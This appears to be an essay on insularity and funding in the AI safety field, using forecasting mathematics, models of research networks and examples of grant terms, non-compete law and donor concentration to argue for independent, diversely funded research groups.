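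In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, "being too insular" was one of the most common answers to a question about the field's mistakes. The survey took place about two years before Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

This is good evidence of a bubble, but weaker evidence of an echo chamber. Overlapping jobs and marriages are common in small fields, a point Transformer makes about universities, and nobody has measured whether they are more common in AI safety than in other fields of its size. The leaders who answered the 2026 survey on existential risk gave estimates from 5% to 95%, so they don't all agree on the danger. Applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years, which should bring in new people, but a small circle of like-minded donors also pays for much of this training.

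### When a dissenter improves a forecast

The social scientist Scott Page calls the following equation the diversity prediction theorem:

(the group's error)² = the average of the members' squared errors − the spread of their forecasts.

The group's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts. The spread is the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the group's.

Suppose three forecasters expect powerful AI in 2030, 2032 and 2034, for an average of 2032. If their employer replaces the person who says 2034 with one who says 2055, the average moves to 2039.

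| Forecasts | AI arrives in | Average squared error of members | Spread | Group's squared error | Group is wrong by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2032, 2034 | 2040 | 66.7 | 2.7 | 64 | 8 years |
| 2030, 2032, 2055 | 2040 | 129.7 | 128.7 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2030, 2032, 2034 | 2031 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2030, 2032, 2055 | 2031 | 192.7 | 128.7 | 64 | 8 years |

If AI arrives in 2040, the newcomer's forecast is off by 15 years, more than anyone else's, but including it makes the group forecast much more accurate because the others are wrong in the opposite direction. If AI arrives in 2031, including it makes the group forecast much less accurate. The newcomer improves the group forecast only if AI arrives after the middle of 2035, which is halfway between the group forecasts with and without the newcomer.

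The theorem doesn't justify hiring people merely because they disagree, since a wild guess increases the average error as well as the spread. Nobody knows the right date yet, so an employer can't choose dissenters by checking whose errors will cancel out. It has to look for people who use different evidence or methods and can explain why they reach a different answer.

Shared errors also limit what a group gains by growing. Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 years, and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is

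10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, three forecasters are typically wrong by 9.3 years, and hiring 27 more reduces that only to 9.0. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces the typical error of three forecasters to 6.8 years.

In *aog's shortform*, the forum user aog calls views about AGI "suspiciously correlated", as if people absorbed them from friends and popular writing. Nobody knows the real correlation, and forecasters may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. aog also suggests that new views usually need a few people with original ideas and a larger group to work out the consequences, which is why aog praised Epoch for having its own intellectual culture. If that's right, one sceptic in an office full of worried people is a poor substitute for a separate organisation where sceptics can develop their ideas together.

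### Why research groups need some stubborn people

The theorem covers a single set of forecasts, but researchers also decide what to investigate next. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled how a group can give up on a good idea too early.

In Zollman's 2007 model, researchers repeatedly choose between a familiar method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is slightly better, though they aren't sure of this. They use whichever method they currently think is better, then update on their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with. If the new method happens to do badly early on, everyone who sees those results may go back to the familiar one, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups in which everybody saw everybody's results agreed faster, but settled on the worse method more often than groups with fewer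 connections.

Independent testing can make a field much less likely to abandon a good method. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a new method works 60% of the time, and researchers will abandon it if it succeeds in four or fewer of its first ten trials. If the whole field relies on one team's trials, it has about a 17% chance of abandoning the method. If three teams each run ten trials before they compare results, the chance that all three abandon it is below 0.5%.

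In 2010 Zollman showed that stubborn researchers can also protect a group, because they keep testing an unpopular idea. His example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause until the 1980s. But his model groups did worse when members were stubborn and also communicated poorly, because they disagreed for too long.

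Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that restricting communication helps only when learning is difficult, for instance when there are few researchers, small samples and little difference between the methods. Research on AI takeover probably meets that condition because direct evidence is scarce. Even then, the models give a reason to include dissenters only if they produce evidence that could correct the field, for example by running experiments on whether AI models scheme, rather than only repeating that the risk is small.

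A funder can copy part of this cheaply by paying two or three teams to study an important question separately and by asking forecasters to write down their estimates before seeing anyone else's.

### How much screening can prevent

Suppose an organisation has 30 staff, and each independently has a 3% chance of founding a company that speeds up AI. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.97³⁰ = 60%.

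To get this chance from 60% to below 5%, the organisation would have to cut each person's chance from 3% to about 0.17%, and no interview can screen people that accurately. The overall chance would be lower than 60% if future founders tended to leave together, as Mechanize's did, but still high enough that a funder of many such groups should expect one to produce a company like Mechanize occasionally.

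Screening by belief also turns away many harmless people. Imagine 100 applicants, 20 of whom are sceptical about AI risk. If 11% of the sceptics and 1% of the others would found such a company, the average across all applicants is 3%. Rejecting every sceptic excludes about two people who would have founded one and 18 who would not have. Thirty staff chosen from the remaining applicants would still have a 26% chance of including at least one future founder.

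It is doubtful even that people worried about AI risk are safer to hire or fund. People who took the risk seriously helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have done far more than Mechanize to advance AI. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, said in the survey of 17 experts that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Anyone screening applicants would have to ask what they think their fears justify, since many of those founders believed the danger was a reason to build AI first.

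### Optimists can earn more

Sceptics have another reason to leave safety organisations. In reply to Leong, Derek Shiller worried that optimists about AI can easily find financial opportunities that depend on their not changing their minds. He thought this unequal reward was bad for everyone's judgment even if the optimists were honest and meant well.

According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. People worried about AI also take jobs at AI companies, but some refuse to, and few people with that worry would found a company like Mechanize.

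A safety organisation can become more uniform without any screening if optimists about AI risk leave faster than worried staff. Suppose it starts with 50 of each, and each year 20% of the optimists but only 5% of the worried staff leave for industry. After three years, about 26 optimists and 43 worried people remain, so the optimists' share has fallen from 50% to 37%. The share will probably fall further if the organisation then recruits through its staff's friends. Meanwhile, AI companies gain more people who see little danger in what they are building.

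People who worry about AI risk also have financial interests. Someone paid by donors who fear AI may find it hard to conclude that the risk is small. They usually earn less than people at AI companies, but losing a grant can be more frightening than missing a chance to get rich.

### What grants and contracts can do

A funder can ask applicants whether they want AI to arrive sooner, own shares in AI companies, or plan to start one. It doesn't have to reject people for their answers. If it finds that it is supporting 20 worried groups and no sceptical ones, it could use the answers to correct this. But applicants will try to guess which answers the funder wants, and honest answers can become outdated, as Jaime Sevilla's changing views on risk showed. Shares and current negotiations are easier to check than beliefs, so it makes sense to ask about those every year.

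Staged grants limit how much a funder can lose. A funder that promises $9 million over three years and pays $3 million a year can keep the remaining $6 million if the organisation changes its purpose after the first year. But a group waiting for its next payment may avoid conclusions the funder won't like. The contract should therefore tie payment to finishing the agreed work and following agreed rules, whatever the research finds.

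US tax rules already require refund clauses in some grants. When a private foundation funds an organisation that isn't a public charity, the recipient must generally promise to repay any money it doesn't use for the grant's purpose. But the organisation's staff keep what they have learned even if it repays the money.

Conflict-of-interest rules can cover the period before someone leaves. They could require staff who are negotiating with an AI company, or planning to start one, to tell the director and withdraw from projects that company might use. Contributors should also know who is paying before they start work, which would have prevented the complaint about FrontierMath.

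A broader rule against using information contrary to the wishes of the people who shared it could also condemn former OpenAI employees who used their experience there to warn about safety, as one critic of the idea pointed out. A confidentiality agreement should name the data it protects and make an exception for reporting danger.

Publication rules need similar limits. A sponsor might reasonably see a paper in advance to correct mistakes, but shouldn't be able to block it or delay it indefinitely. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there searched research for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. He spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check his account. A safety funder with the same power could suppress favorable findings about AI just as easily.

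Non-compete clauses, which look like the most direct solution, are almost useless in California. State law voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions such as the sale of a company. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to exempt narrower restrictions on employees. Since January 2024, it has been illegal even to include a void non-compete in an employment contract, and workers can sue employers who do. Employers can still protect trade secrets and forbid staff to run a competing business while employed.

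Other places are less strict. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide, but a Texas court struck down its rule in 2024 and the commission dropped its appeal the next year. English courts will enforce a clause that goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. A research charity might struggle to show that a start-up selling training data threatened its business. Even an enforceable clause would put off many of the independent-minded people a forecasting group needs.

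### Money from several sources

An organisation with one large donor has to worry about what that donor thinks. An organisation with four donors who each supply a quarter of its budget can publish something that offends one of them and survive. Several donors can also support rival organisations. In February 2026 Leong was surprised that nobody had tried to fund a competitor to Epoch, and he thought this needn't require staff to share the same views. JoshYou, who works at Epoch, replied that he could think of seven groups that already overlapped with it substantially, including METR and the AI Futures Project, and that he would welcome more.

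Donors aren't independent of each other if they take the same advice or own the same shares. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, for example, both invested early in Anthropic. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. Not all of this will go to AI safety, but even a small part could reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving.

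It would also tie more of the field's income to the success of one AI company. Suppose a foundation has $2 billion, three-quarters of it in Anthropic shares. If a slowdown halved the share price, the foundation would lose $750 million. Its managers might support a slowdown anyway, as Amodei has, but grantees who want to argue for one could reasonably wonder whether they would lose their funding. The foundation can reduce this conflict by selling the shares early and publishing what it still holds. It could also let people with no stake in AI companies decide on grants that might affect the share price.
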